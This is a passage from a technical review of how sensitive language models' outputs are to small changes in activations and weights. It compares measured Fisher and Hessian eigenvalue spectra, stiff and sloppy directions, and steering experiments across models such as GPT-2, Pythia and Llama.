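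Picozzi contrasts this with the output side, where a theorem by Chentsov singles out the Fisher measure. It is the only one, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when outcomes are split into finer ones in fixed proportions. No such theorem picks out a measure of length for activations. "A few stiff directions" thus means something only relative to a yardstick, which one can write as a matrix R so that the squared length of a step is δᵀRδ. Stiff directions are then the leading solutions of the generalized eigenvalue problem

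Gv = μRv

A step along v with length 1, as measured by R, changes the output by about μ/2 nats. If R is the identity matrix, this is ordinary Euclidean length and the μ are the ordinary eigenvalues of G. After a change of coordinates, R must be converted by the same rule as G, which keeps the μ the same.

Picozzi tested how much the choice of coordinates matters on 12 prompts in Pythia-410M, a small open model. He computed the step that achieves a given effect with little change in output, using Euclidean length to limit the step's size. When he changed the coordinates and converted the length measure to match, he recovered the same step to within one part in a trillion. When he instead used Euclidean length in the new coordinates, the new step typically differed from the original by more than the original's own length.

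The native coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, because normalization layers compute an activation's size in them. Stretching the axes would give a transformer that no longer has the standard form. But Euclidean length in these coordinates doesn't account for how much activations normally vary in each direction, so a step of length 1 counts as equally large where they vary by 10 and where they vary by 0.01.

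The natural alternative is to measure steps in standard deviations. If C is the covariance matrix of activations over a sample of text, this means setting R = C⁻¹, and the values of μ are then the eigenvalues of CG. They don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because C changes along with the activations. When C and G have the same eigenvectors, each μ is the ordinary eigenvalue λ times the variance along that direction. For example, a direction with λ = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has μ = 0.01, while one with λ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10 has μ = 1. The second direction is less stiff when steps are measured by Euclidean length, but a hundred times stiffer when they are measured in standard deviations.

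Measuring changes in activations by Euclidean length suits questions about artificial interventions of a given size, while measuring them relative to natural variance suits questions about which natural differences between texts affect the output. With the variance-based measure, however, a direction along which activations never vary in the sample has a μ of zero, even if a push along it would strongly affect the output. Such directions also leave C without an inverse, but one can still use CG or add a small constant to the variances. The results therefore depend on the choice of text, as they depended on the choice of experiments for the biological models.

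### Large steps

The quadratic formula gives the same divergence for a step and its reverse, but in the three-token example the actual divergences differ. For a step of length 2 along the stiff direction, the formula gives 0.33 nats. The actual divergence is 0.17 nats if the step favors the first token, because that token already had most of the probability, and 0.63 nats if it favors the second.

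At an earlier layer, J also changes along the step, which adds a second source of error. Picozzi derived the next term in the expansion, which grows with the cube of the step length, and split it into a part for the lopsidedness of the output distribution and a part for the curvature of the later layers. On four prompts in Pythia-410M, the first part alone differed from numerical estimates of this term by 0.345 on average. Including the curvature reduced the error to 0.018. The curvature of the later layers therefore accounts for much of the error in G, so the output probabilities alone aren't enough to correct it.

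As in the biological models, such errors matter most in sloppy directions. Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate, which shrinks in proportion to the smallest eigenvalue considered. This guarantee is much stricter than necessary for finding a good direction. In small synthetic models, their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius, and the direction computed from G still almost coincided with the true optimum. A list of stiff directions could therefore remain useful at distances where the predicted number of nats is unreliable, but we can't assume the same of a list of safe directions.

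### Effects on later tokens

G as defined so far covers only the next token, but attention heads also pass information to later positions. A direction might encode that the speaker is a child, or that a bracket is still open, and have no effect on the next word but a large one 50 words later. Such a direction would look perfectly sloppy in G.

The remedy is to add up the sensitivities at all later positions. Let J_t be the Jacobian from the altered activation to the final activation at position t, and H_t the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows at that position. For a fixed continuation of the text,

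G_seq = Σ J_tᵀH_tJ_t

The divergence between two distributions over whole continuations is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over continuations that the original model would write. Averaging G_seq over such continuations therefore gives the exact second-order formula for the whole text. No term is negative, so adding positions never makes a direction less sensitive. A direction with a sensitivity of 0.01 at each of 500 tokens has a total of 5. For a fixed threshold, the number of stiff directions can only stay the same or grow, so next-token spectra may understate that number. After the last layer, G_seq and the next-token matrix are identical because no attention head remains to carry the change to later positions.

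Picozzi computed the next-token matrix G only at the end of each prompt, but measured the summed divergence over fixed continuations. For the same intended effect, activation changes chosen with G disturbed the continuations about a third to a sixth as much as changes chosen by Euclidean length. Next-token sensitivity therefore carries over to later tokens to some extent, at least for the two behaviors and four small models he tested.

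Even the summed divergence doesn't measure how much the meaning of a text changes. If an intervention makes a model more likely to begin its answer with "No" instead of "Yes", the rest of the answer will differ too. But given the same first word, the model may assign the same probabilities to the following words with or without the intervention, in which case only the first word adds to the sum.

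### The case for many sensitive directions

The popular superposition hypothesis leads to a different expectation. It holds that a language model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This can work because only a small share of the features is active in any one text. Because of the overlaps, each active feature still produces interference, a faint false signal along many other features' directions. These signals could accumulate if a network computes with the features over many layers.

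*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) builds on theoretical work by Hänni and colleagues (2024), who argued that such a network has to correct these errors. It must suppress the interference while preserving genuine signals, so it should respond more strongly to a push along a feature direction than along a generic mixture of features. Because the network has far more features than dimensions, it should also have far more privileged directions than dimensions.

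No quadratic form can single out thousands of overlapping directions, because in d dimensions it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors are perpendicular. If the features are spread evenly over the space, any quadratic form gives them, on average, exactly the same sensitivity as random directions. For example, if three feature directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, contribute equally to the quadratic form, their contributions add up to the same sensitivity in every direction, so sensitivity is no higher along the features than between them.

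Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that a quadratic form is inadequate even without superposition. If two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4 and 1, an equal mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than the weaker feature's. If both features have the same sensitivity, every mixture of them has that sensitivity too.

They therefore propose a more general response, in which the effect of a perturbation depends on the sum of its components along each feature, each raised to a power p. For p = 2, this sum is a quadratic form. For p = 4, a push divided equally between two perpendicular, equally sensitive features gives a sum half as large as a push of the same length along one of them. Higher powers reduce the sum for mixtures further. In perturbation tests on six models, they found exponents modestly above 2 for likely feature directions.

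This argument limits what we can learn from G, but it doesn't refute the idea of a few stiff directions. G describes only how the output responds to very small steps from one activation. Error correction would make the output nearly constant over such steps, even along feature directions, and the difference between features and mixtures would appear only over larger steps. Stiff directions can also differ between inputs, so a model with 100,000 features could still have few stiff directions on any given input if most features have little bearing on what comes next in that text.

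Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention a possibility that doesn't require fixed feature directions. Activations may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the later layers may push small deviations back toward this surface. In that case, directions off the surface would be sloppy, at least some directions along it would be stiff, and the stiff directions would change from point to point as the surface curves. The dimension of the surface would then limit the number of stiff directions at each point, however many concepts the model can represent.

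## Measured sensitivity spectra in activation space

Theory allows anything from a nearly even spectrum to an extremely steep one at early layers, so the spectrum has to be measured. Its eigenvalues are only worth measuring if the quadratic formula holds for small steps. Picozzi's 99 comparisons confirmed that it does at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* reports a similar check, in which the formula predicted the KL divergence well once the steps were large enough to cause a measurable change. The formula was much less accurate at predicting the change in loss on the actual next token, which depended mostly on the gradient. The eigenvalues of G therefore measure how far a prediction moves, but not whether it gets better or worse.

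### At the output end

Picozzi's most detailed spectra are for H, the Fisher matrix at the final activation. For each prompt, he kept the 512 most likely tokens, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 and computed the eigenvalues of H. The 1/rank law for ranks 2 to 80 comes from these spectra, and a calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same result. Exact spectra from nine models had a median exponent of 1.16 in this range.

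The law doesn't hold for the whole spectrum. Picozzi compared five kinds of curve and found that a single power law fitted best in fewer than 7% of cases. In every case, the eigenvalues fell faster after a certain rank. The median exponent beyond that rank was 1.73, which means that doubling the rank divides the eigenvalue by 3.3 instead of 2. The change came roughly a third of the way through the spectrum, near rank 300 in models with 768-dimensional activations and between about 600 and 720 in models with 2,048 dimensions.

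To find the cause of the bend, he replaced the model's probabilities with an exact power law, the unembedding matrix with a random one, or both. With real probabilities and a random matrix, the tail was still steeper than the rest of the spectrum by 0.47 in the exponent. With both replaced, the extra steepness disappeared. So the bend comes mainly from very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities fall faster than a power law, and the real unembedding matrix adds a smaller amount.

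There is probably no wide gap between stiff and sloppy directions. Such a gap would keep the effective dimension nearly constant over a range of thresholds. Picozzi lowered the threshold from a hundredth to a hundred-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue in ten models. A smooth curve that rises steadily and levels off only near the model's full width predicted the effective dimension with a typical error of 0.5% of that width. The steady decline over ranks 2 to 80 is also evidence against a gap.

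He also predicted the spectrum without computing any eigenvalues, by sorting the distance-weighted token probabilities and using the k-th largest as an estimate of the k-th eigenvalue. In nine models that he had not used to design the method, the estimates for ranks 8 to 32 were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23, and the estimated effective dimension by about 3 to 5% of its maximum.

The 1/rank law is based on a standardized unembedding matrix, which stretches every direction of the final activation equally and so removes any unevenness caused by the real matrix amplifying some directions more than others. In native coordinates, the top five directions held 55% of the total sensitivity on natural text in six models, compared with the 32% that an exact 1/rank law over 768 directions would give. Sensitivity is therefore more concentrated in the top directions than the law suggests,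 though the directions outside the top five still hold almost half of it.

### At the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues computed all 768 eigenvalues of G at four of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, using 100 prompts per layer. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The largest eigenvalue was typically 50 to 95 million times the smallest.

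They summarize each spectrum by its effective rank, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum, which requires no threshold. If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, the effective rank is k. The participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, also equals k in that case, but small eigenvalues affect it less. The participation ratio at each layer can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures for how far G is from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix.

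Comparing the effective rank with the participation ratio helps indicate the shape of the spectrum, because a long tail of small eigenvalues raises the effective rank more. The last two columns of the table give the effective rank that a purely geometric or pure power-law spectrum would have with the measured participation ratio.

| Layer | Median effective rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank if geometric | Effective rank if power law |
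|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 29 | 9 | 13 | 39 |
| 9 | 117 | 33 | 45 | 159 |
| 11 | 131 | 30 | 41 | 147 |

At every layer, the measured effective rank is closer to the power-law value but somewhat below it, as we would expect from a power law with a steeper tail, like the one Picozzi found at the output. The drop of six orders of magnitude also requires a steeper tail, since a 1/rank law over 768 directions falls by less than three. The matching exponents are about 1.0 at layers 9 and 11, 1.3 at layer 6 and 1.4 at layer 3. These estimates are rough because they combine medians over prompts that differ a lot. At layer 11, for example, the middle half of the prompts had effective ranks from 52 to 154.

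From layer 11 back to layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the effective rank falls sevenfold, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue only doubles. The additional layers before the output mainly raise the largest eigenvalues relative to the middle of the spectrum. The early layers come closest to having a few stiff directions, while sensitivity near the output is spread over a hundred or more directions.

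*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* reports the same trend on ordinary web and encyclopedia text. In all the models tested, the participation ratio grew gradually with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions. The paper also compares random steps of equal length within the space spanned by the top eigenvectors and perpendicular to it. Steps within that space changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap typically widened toward the output. The widening gap is compatible with a rising participation ratio, because more directions can share most of the sensitivity while the rest become even less sensitive.

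Picozzi's evidence on depth is less direct. Using G instead of Euclidean length to choose a steering step reduced side effects by a factor of 11.8 at a quarter of the model's depth and 6.6 at three quarters. We would expect this if sensitivity is more uneven at early layers.

### Larger models

Wang and colleagues approximated G for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B using only the 1,000 most likely tokens. They multiplied G by 70 random vectors to find the space in which it acts most strongly, then computed the 50 leading eigenvalues in that space. The median effective rank was 4.3, 5.6 and 4.5 at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama, and 3.2, 4.5 and 6.1 at layers 6, 18 and 27 of Qwen.

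For these prompts, 50 directions capture most of the sensitivity. The low effective ranks don't show this by themselves, because an effective rank computed from 50 eigenvalues can't exceed 50. Better evidence is that the smallest retained eigenvalue was typically between 2,900 and 120,000 times smaller than the largest. With 1,000 tokens, G has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues. Even if the 949 that the approximation leaves out were all as large as the smallest one retained, they would add up to no more than a third of the largest. The eigenvalues also decline much more steeply than at the output end of Picozzi's models. If they were proportional to 1/rank, the 50th would be 50 times smaller than the first. Matching the measured ratios would take 1/rank raised to a power between 2 and 3.

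The prompts were unusual, however. Wang and colleagues wanted to steer verb forms, so they used only positions where the model's three most likely next tokens all came from a list of verb pairs such as "run" and "runs" and had a combined probability of at least 70%. Fewer than 1% of the text sequences they scanned met this condition. A prediction concentrated on so few tokens should have few stiff directions in any model. Picozzi's contexts had a long tail of unlikely tokens. An approximation with 50 directions and 1,000 tokens might therefore miss much more on ordinary text.

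The choice of prompts doesn't fully explain the low numbers, because the same condition applied to GPT-2 Small, and its effective rank three quarters of the way through the model was about 20 times that of the two larger models. Larger models may be more confident even on prompts that pass the test, and the approximation removes part of the tail. The architectures also differ, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

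Picozzi's results at the output don't suggest that larger models have fewer stiff directions. The exponent stays near 1 over a hundredfold range of model sizes, and the bend moves outward slightly faster than the width grows. If eigenvalues fall as 1/rank, about 100 directions have eigenvalues above a hundredth of the largest, whatever the model's width. Those directions make up 13% of the space in a model with 768 dimensions and 2% in one with 4,096, so the stiff fraction can shrink as models grow even if the number of stiff directions doesn't.

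### Maps that are exact for one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) found spectra that look even more concentrated. In many transformers, every operation multiplies a vector by a matrix or number that depends on the input. Attention, for example, mixes vectors using weights computed from those same vectors. Golden fixes these matrices and numbers at the values they take for one text, which leaves a single matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden did this for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters.

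The singular values of such a matrix measure how strongly it stretches different directions. Golden summarizes them by their stable rank, the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so nearly all of the sum comes from a single direction. The stable ranks for later tokens were higher. The leading directions on the output side often correspond to plausible next words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for Llama 3.2 3B included "most" and "first".

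But these singular values don't measure sensitivity. For example, if an operation divides a vector by its own length, doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the sensitivity in that direction is zero. Freezing the length at its current value turns the operation into multiplication by a constant, and doubling the vector then doubles the result. The frozen map therefore responds strongly to a change that has no effect on the original operation's output. Golden notes that the map is exact only for the input it was computed from and changes greatly a short distance away. A stable rank near 1 shows that one direction is almost enough to rebuild the first token's contribution, but small changes to the activation in many other directions could still affect the output.

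Golden also found that the stable rank falls with depth, whereas the effective rank in GPT-2 Small rises. The trends differ because Golden's maps run from the input to a given layer, so they lengthen with depth, while G describes the path from a given layer to the output, which gets shorter. In both cases a longer path leaves fewer dominant directions, which fits the idea that uneven stretching builds up from layer to layer.

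### Whether prompts share their stiff directions

Each of these spectra describes a single input. A tool that uses the same directions for every input depends on the spectrum of the averaged matrix, which is flatter if stiff directions differ between inputs. Even partly overlapping directions can flatten it. If two prompts each have a single stiff direction of equal strength, 60 degrees apart, the average of their matrices has an effective rank of 1.75, close to the 2 that perpendicular directions would give.

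If we scale the matrices of n prompts to the same total and average them, the effective rank of the average lies between the geometric mean of the individual effective ranks and n times that mean. The two 8-billion-parameter models have an effective rank of about 5 per prompt, so the average matrix over 100 prompts for either model could have an effective rank anywhere from 5 to 500.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports an averaged spectrum for GPT-2 Medium, halfway through the model. The top 128 directions held only half of the total sensitivity, which implies an effective rank of more than 100, or about 10% of the dimensions. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, the median effective rank for single prompts was 29, or 4% of the dimensions. This suggests that different prompts add different stiff directions, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the models and texts differ,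 the averaged spectrum comes from the covariance of gradients, and the single prompts had few likely next tokens.

The same spectrum gives firmer evidence about sloppy directions, because the bottom half of the directions accounted for less than 0.01% of the total sensitivity. Sensitivities are never negative, so they can't cancel in an average, and a direction with almost no average sensitivity must be sloppy for nearly all the inputs in the sample. Half of GPT-2 Medium's activation space therefore seems to be sloppy for ordinary text. A rare kind of input could still be an exception. If it made up one in 10,000 of the sample and had typical total sensitivity, all of that sensitivity could lie in the bottom half without raising that half's share above about 0.01%.

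Picozzi's steering experiments also suggest that prompts only partly share their stiff directions. He computed one fixed activation change using G averaged over four reference prompts, and another using G averaged over the four prompts he wanted to influence. For the same intended effect, the first disturbed the continuations of the reference prompts at most half as much as the second. If all prompts had the same stiff directions, the choice of prompts to average over would hardly matter. He also tried to sort the vocabulary into fixed groups of tokens that are interchangeable along the main output directions. The groups described the contexts he built them from reasonably well, but failed in all six tests on new contexts.

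Stiff directions also change between layers, even though all layers use the same residual stream, so those from the end of the model are a poor guide to its earlier layers. Wang and colleagues compared steering directions computed from G with ones computed from H, as if the output's stiff directions also applied at the earlier layer. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.11 at layer 3 and 0.29 at layer 11 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

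Activation directions can't be compared directly across models because the models' coordinates are unrelated. Picozzi instead compared how each model's top output directions change the probabilities of the same words. The changes overlapped, but about 89% of the overlap among the stiffest directions also appeared in a control that kept the size of each word's change and randomized its direction. The remaining overlap was 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.013 for directions ranked 90 to 120. Most of the similarity thus comes from the models giving high probability to the same words.

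## Measured sensitivity spectra in parameter space

A change to one weight affects the model on every input, so a parameter spectrum is an average over text. A direction looks stiff only if moving along it changes the output on many inputs, or changes it enormously on a few. Nobody can compute more than a tiny part of the spectrum for a large model.

### Ten classes, ten stiff directions

Before 2025, most of the evidence came from small image classifiers. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Hessian has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and roughly as many large outliers as there are classes.

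*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) examines the bulk more closely, using Fisher spectra of ResNet20, an image network with about 270,000 weights, trained to sort pictures into 10 classes. About ten eigenvalues were large. Below them, the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/λ, so each tenfold range of λ contained about the same number. Classic sloppy models show the same geometric decay, but here it extended across thousands of dimensions. It developed during training, as moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, the network still learned to reproduce all of them, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common instead. The spectrum can therefore depend on what the network has to learn, even when the architecture and pictures are the same.

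*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a power law instead. If the density of eigenvalues λ is proportional to 1/λ^β, the eigenvalue at a given rank is proportional to 1/rank^s, with s = 1/(β − 1). A density of 1/λ² therefore gives the 1/rank law, and each factor-of-ten range of λ holds ten times as many eigenvalues as the next range up.

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so if the pattern carries over, we should expect thousands of stiff directions rather than ten.

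### Lanczos estimation

The Lanczos method estimates eigenvalues from products of the Hessian H with chosen vectors v. In their measurements on language models, Granziol and Juarev compute Hv from two gradients of the loss, one with the weights moved a small distance ε along v and one with them moved ε in the opposite direction. They subtract the second gradient from the first and divide by 2ε.

The method starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and computes Hq₁. It then removes the part of Hq₁ that lies along q₁ and rescales the rest to length 1, which gives a second vector q₂ perpendicular to q₁. Each further step multiplies the newest vector by H, removes the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescales again. After m steps, an m × m matrix describes how H acts within the space these m vectors span. This matrix is small enough to compute its eigenvalues exactly, and they serve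 as estimates of H's eigenvalues.

Each estimate also has a weight, the share of the random starting vector that it accounts for. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains that every eigenvector accounts for an equal share of a random vector on average, so the weights approximate the fraction of all eigenvalues that lie near each estimate. In a model with 120 billion parameters, however, that share is about eight trillionths, so a thousand stiff directions would together have a weight of less than one hundred-millionth.

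*PyHessian* (2019) notes that q Lanczos steps yield q eigenvalue estimates. Ten steps from one starting vector therefore represent billions of eigenvalues with ten estimates. In exact arithmetic, the result reproduces the averages of the eigenvalues' first through 19th powers, with each eigenvalue weighted by the starting vector's share along its eigenvector. The method cannot distinguish two spectra that agree on these weighted averages.

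Ten steps show reasonably well how far the spectrum extends. Each estimate is the true curvature along some direction, so it can't lie above the largest eigenvalue or below the smallest. If one estimate is −50, at least one eigenvalue is −50 or lower, apart from numerical error. But ten steps aren't enough to establish how the middle of the spectrum decays, how many directions are stiff, or whether there is a gap.

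### Language models

The largest model with a measured spectrum is OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) ran ten Lanczos steps on it, using 64-token passages from wikitext-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular, which can produce false copies of eigenvalues. The usual remedy is to correct each new vector against all the earlier ones, but one vector for this model takes up 240 gigabytes even at two bytes per entry, so they kept only the most recent ones. They saw no obvious sign of such errors after ten steps.

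The estimates included very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev conclude that the model has not memorized these articles, since the loss could still fall steeply, and suggest a possible connection to hallucination. They call the plot "only indicative" because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on and could not repeat the test with different amounts of text.

The negative eigenvalues can only come from the error-weighted term that separates the Hessian from the Fisher matrix. For this model and this text, the Hessian is therefore a poor substitute for the Fisher matrix, which measures changes in output. A weight change that lowers the loss still changes the predictions. Other studies also find negative eigenvalues. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) adds the magnitude of the most negative one to the whole spectrum so that it can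 take the matrix's square root.

Granziol and Juarev checked their method more thoroughly on Pythia-160M, a small open model. A few eigenvalues were clearly separated from the bulk when the step ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. They disappeared at 0.00001 and 0.01, where the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much text made little difference. A study with a poorly chosen ε could therefore miss the stiff directions.

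Tang and colleagues (2025) reported power laws in the Hessians of image networks and language models with fewer than a billion parameters. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), those fits cover a fixed number of leading eigenvalues above a positive cutoff. The fits are evidence of a broad range of sensitivities among the leading directions, but they don't cover the great majority of directions.

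The best evidence on the shape of the spectrum comes from a smaller model, a transformer with 168 million weights that Meterez and colleagues trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. They measured both the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a language model is the Fisher matrix. They argue that 10 to 20 Lanczos steps resolve the tail poorly, so they used far more, with error bands, and could follow the eigenvalues down over six orders of magnitude.

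The spectrum often split into two parts. The size of the upper part, or head, depended on the vocabulary, and most of the head came from the unembedding matrix. Below it was a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1 for every training batch size tested. Image classifiers have about as many stiff directions as classes, and this finding seems to carry over to language models. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, that means thousands of stiff directions, though 8,192 is only 0.005% of the model's 168 million parameters.

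The exponent is close to the one that Picozzi fitted for activations at the output end. If eigenvalues fell as 1/rank across all 168 million directions, the top 10 would hold 15% of the total sensitivity, the top 8,192 would hold 49%, and reaching 90% would take about 24 million. The largest eigenvalues don't follow the tail's power law, and the tail probably steepens at some point, so the true distribution may be more concentrated. But in a model this size, the tail has so many directions that even a small average sensitivity adds up.

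Meterez and colleagues also tested whether a quadratic approximation of the loss describes real training. They built the approximation at a checkpoint, continued training on it, and compared the result with the original run. When they started 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at least another 8% of the training budget, or about 250 million tokens. When they started at the halfway point, it failed immediately for two of the three batch sizes and after 1.9% of the budget for the third. So late in training, the eigenvalues describe the loss over distances that matter in practice, at least along the path that training takes.

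### Stiff directions across layers

A common shortcut treats the Hessian as block-diagonal, computing the curvature for each layer separately and ignoring how changes in different layers interact. If this were accurate, one could look for stiff directions layer by layer. Granziol and Juarev tested it by multiplying the full Hessian by a random vector with components in all layers. For each layer, they compared the result with the one they got after setting the vector to zero in all other layers.

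On the 28-layer Qwen-0.6B, the two differed on average by 94% of the full result's length, and their cosine similarity was 0.31. On a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, after further training on coding problems, the average difference was 121% and the average cosine similarity was 0.004. The match was clearly better only in the last layer.

The shortcut fails because each layer interacts with 27 others, and their contributions add up. Each interaction can be weaker than the curvature within a layer and still produce these numbers. If the interaction with every other layer were about 0.6 times as strong as the curvature within the layer, a random vector would give a similarity of 0.31 and a difference of 95%, almost exactly the values for Qwen. A stiff direction in a language model probably involves many layers, just as stiff directions in the biological models mixed many rate constants.

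Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. They prove that the Hessian becomes nearly block-diagonal as the number of classes grows, and suggest that this may apply to language models because of their huge vocabularies. But their proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training. These models don't have interactions between dozens of trained layers, so both results can be correct.

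### From activation spectra to weight spectra

The parameter spectrum of a single weight matrix follows largely from two activation spectra. Suppose the matrix W turns an input activation a into an output y = Wa, and let δ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to y. If we change W by a small matrix D, the output changes by Da and the log-probability by δᵀDa. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product δaᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ.

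Now let D = εuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. The output changes by ε(v·a)u, a step in the direction u whose length depends on how strongly the input points along v. With G as the pullback Fisher matrix at the layer's output, the change in the prediction is

KL ≈ ½ε² (v·a)² (uᵀGu)

We can average this over text by assuming that the size of the input along v is unrelated to the sensitivity along u. The average is then ½ε²μλ, where μ is the mean of (v·a)² and λ is the mean of uᵀGu. If v is an eigenvector of the average of aaᵀ and u is an eigenvector of the averaged G, μλ is an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for W. A weight direction is thus stiff if inputs are large along v and the output is sensitive to changes along u.

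This approximation is called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by averaging aaᵀ and δδᵀ separately over about 20 million tokens. If the predicted tokens come from the model's own distribution, the average of δδᵀ is the averaged G. K-FAC doesn't account for interactions between layers or for the same matrix acting at every token position.

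The table shows what happens when two equal spectra over 768 directions combine into one with 768², or about 590,000.

| Each of the two spectra | Top-10 share before | Top-10 share after | Directions above 1/100 of the largest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eigenvalue half the previous one | 99.9% | 81% | 7 | 28 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 41% | 7% | 100 | 482 |

Under the 1/i law, the number of stiff directions grows much more slowly than the total number of directions, so the stiff fraction falls from 13% to 0.08%. The top ten directions also lose most of their dominance. Parameter space can therefore look sloppier than activation space when measured by the stiff fraction, but less sloppy when measured by the dominance of the top ten directions.

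Both factors are uneven in practice. On the input side, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the variance of feed-forward activations with a power law. In its synthetic examples, fewer than a tenth of the directions account for 80% of the variance when the exponent exceeds about 1.2.

The outer product also affects where training changes the weights, because a gradient step can only move a matrix along directions in which its inputs are nonzero. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared seven base models with 14 versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. They measured how much of the weight change lay in the 50 main directions of the input activations. For the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly an attention head attends to each token, this share was on average twice that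 of a random change. In a controlled test on Pythia-410M, ordinary text prediction, instruction tuning and preference training all produced such an excess, as expected if it comes from the activations rather than the training objective.

But with 4,096-dimensional activations, twice the random share is only 2.4% of the squared length of the weight change, so nearly all of the change lies outside the directions in which inputs are largest. Ruscio and Thompson point out that contributions from different tokens can cancel in the total gradient, and that the optimizer weakens the concentration further. A list of stiff weight directions is therefore a poor guide to what training has changed.

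### Data or depth

Uneven spectra may result from uneven data. Mao and colleagues start from an experiment on image classifiers with 0.6 to 50 million weights. The networks differed in architecture and training method, and the experimenters recorded each one's predictions throughout training. Each set of predictions is a point in a space with up to hundreds of millions of dimensions. A two-dimensional map preserved 71% of the pairwise distances between these points, by the measure they used, and a 50-dimensional map preserved 98%.

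Mao and colleagues use simple linear models to trace this narrowness to the data. These models are easy to analyze and follow similar paths when trained on the same images. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the data's correlation matrix by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. If α is 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, then after 100 steps the error along the first eigenvector has practically vanished, and the errors along the other three have shrunk by 99%, 39% and 5%, respectively. The predictions have moved a long way along the first two directions and hardly at all along the last, and they would move even less along any directions with smaller eigenvalues. Mao and colleagues show that the dimension of the path also depends on the number of steps and on how large the starting weights are compared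 with the weights that solve the task.

The measured eigenvalues fall off sharply for images, sounds and text. The text eigenvalues come from the internal features of BERT, an earlier language model, so part of the decay may come from BERT rather than from the language. Training paths also differ from the stiff directions of one trained model, because networks can move through a narrow set of predictions during training even if their final predictions are sensitive to many combinations of weights.

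Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Data* that a gap between Hessian eigenvalues can arise without uneven data. They analyze deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and choose data that are equally strong in every relevant direction. The nonzero eigenvalues still form two clusters, and the ratio of the upper cluster's eigenvalues to the lower's equals the number of layers.

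The smallest case, a network that multiplies its input by L numbers that all equal 1, shows why. Raising any one of the numbers by a small amount raises the output by the same amount. Raising all of them together by ε/√L, a step of total length ε, changes the output by ε√L, so the eigenvalue is L. In a larger network, some output changes can be produced by every layer and have eigenvalue L, while others can be produced only by the first layer or only by the last and have eigenvalue 1.

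Deng and colleagues claim that uneven data aren't necessary for uneven spectra, though they accept that such data also produce them. Their mechanism is too weak to explain the spectra of language models by itself. With 32 layers, it would account for a ratio of 32 between eigenvalues, but Meterez and colleagues followed the eigenvalues over a factor of a million. The shuffled-label experiment by Bauer and colleagues shows that the task matters even when inputs and architecture stay the same. The head also depends on vocabulary size, which suggests that the number of possible outputs is another cause.

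### Equally good networks with different weights

If performance depends on only a few combinations of parameters, systems that work equally well can differ greatly in the rest. Bauer and colleagues use this to explain why living things that seem close to optimal vary so much. In their model of a retina, light receptors scattered at random capture almost as much information as receptors in a regular grid. In a model of three types of neurons that control a crab's feeding rhythm, the eigenvalues for 20 parameters cover ten orders of magnitude. Some combinations of parameters can therefore vary 100,000 times as much as others and have the same effect on the rhythm.

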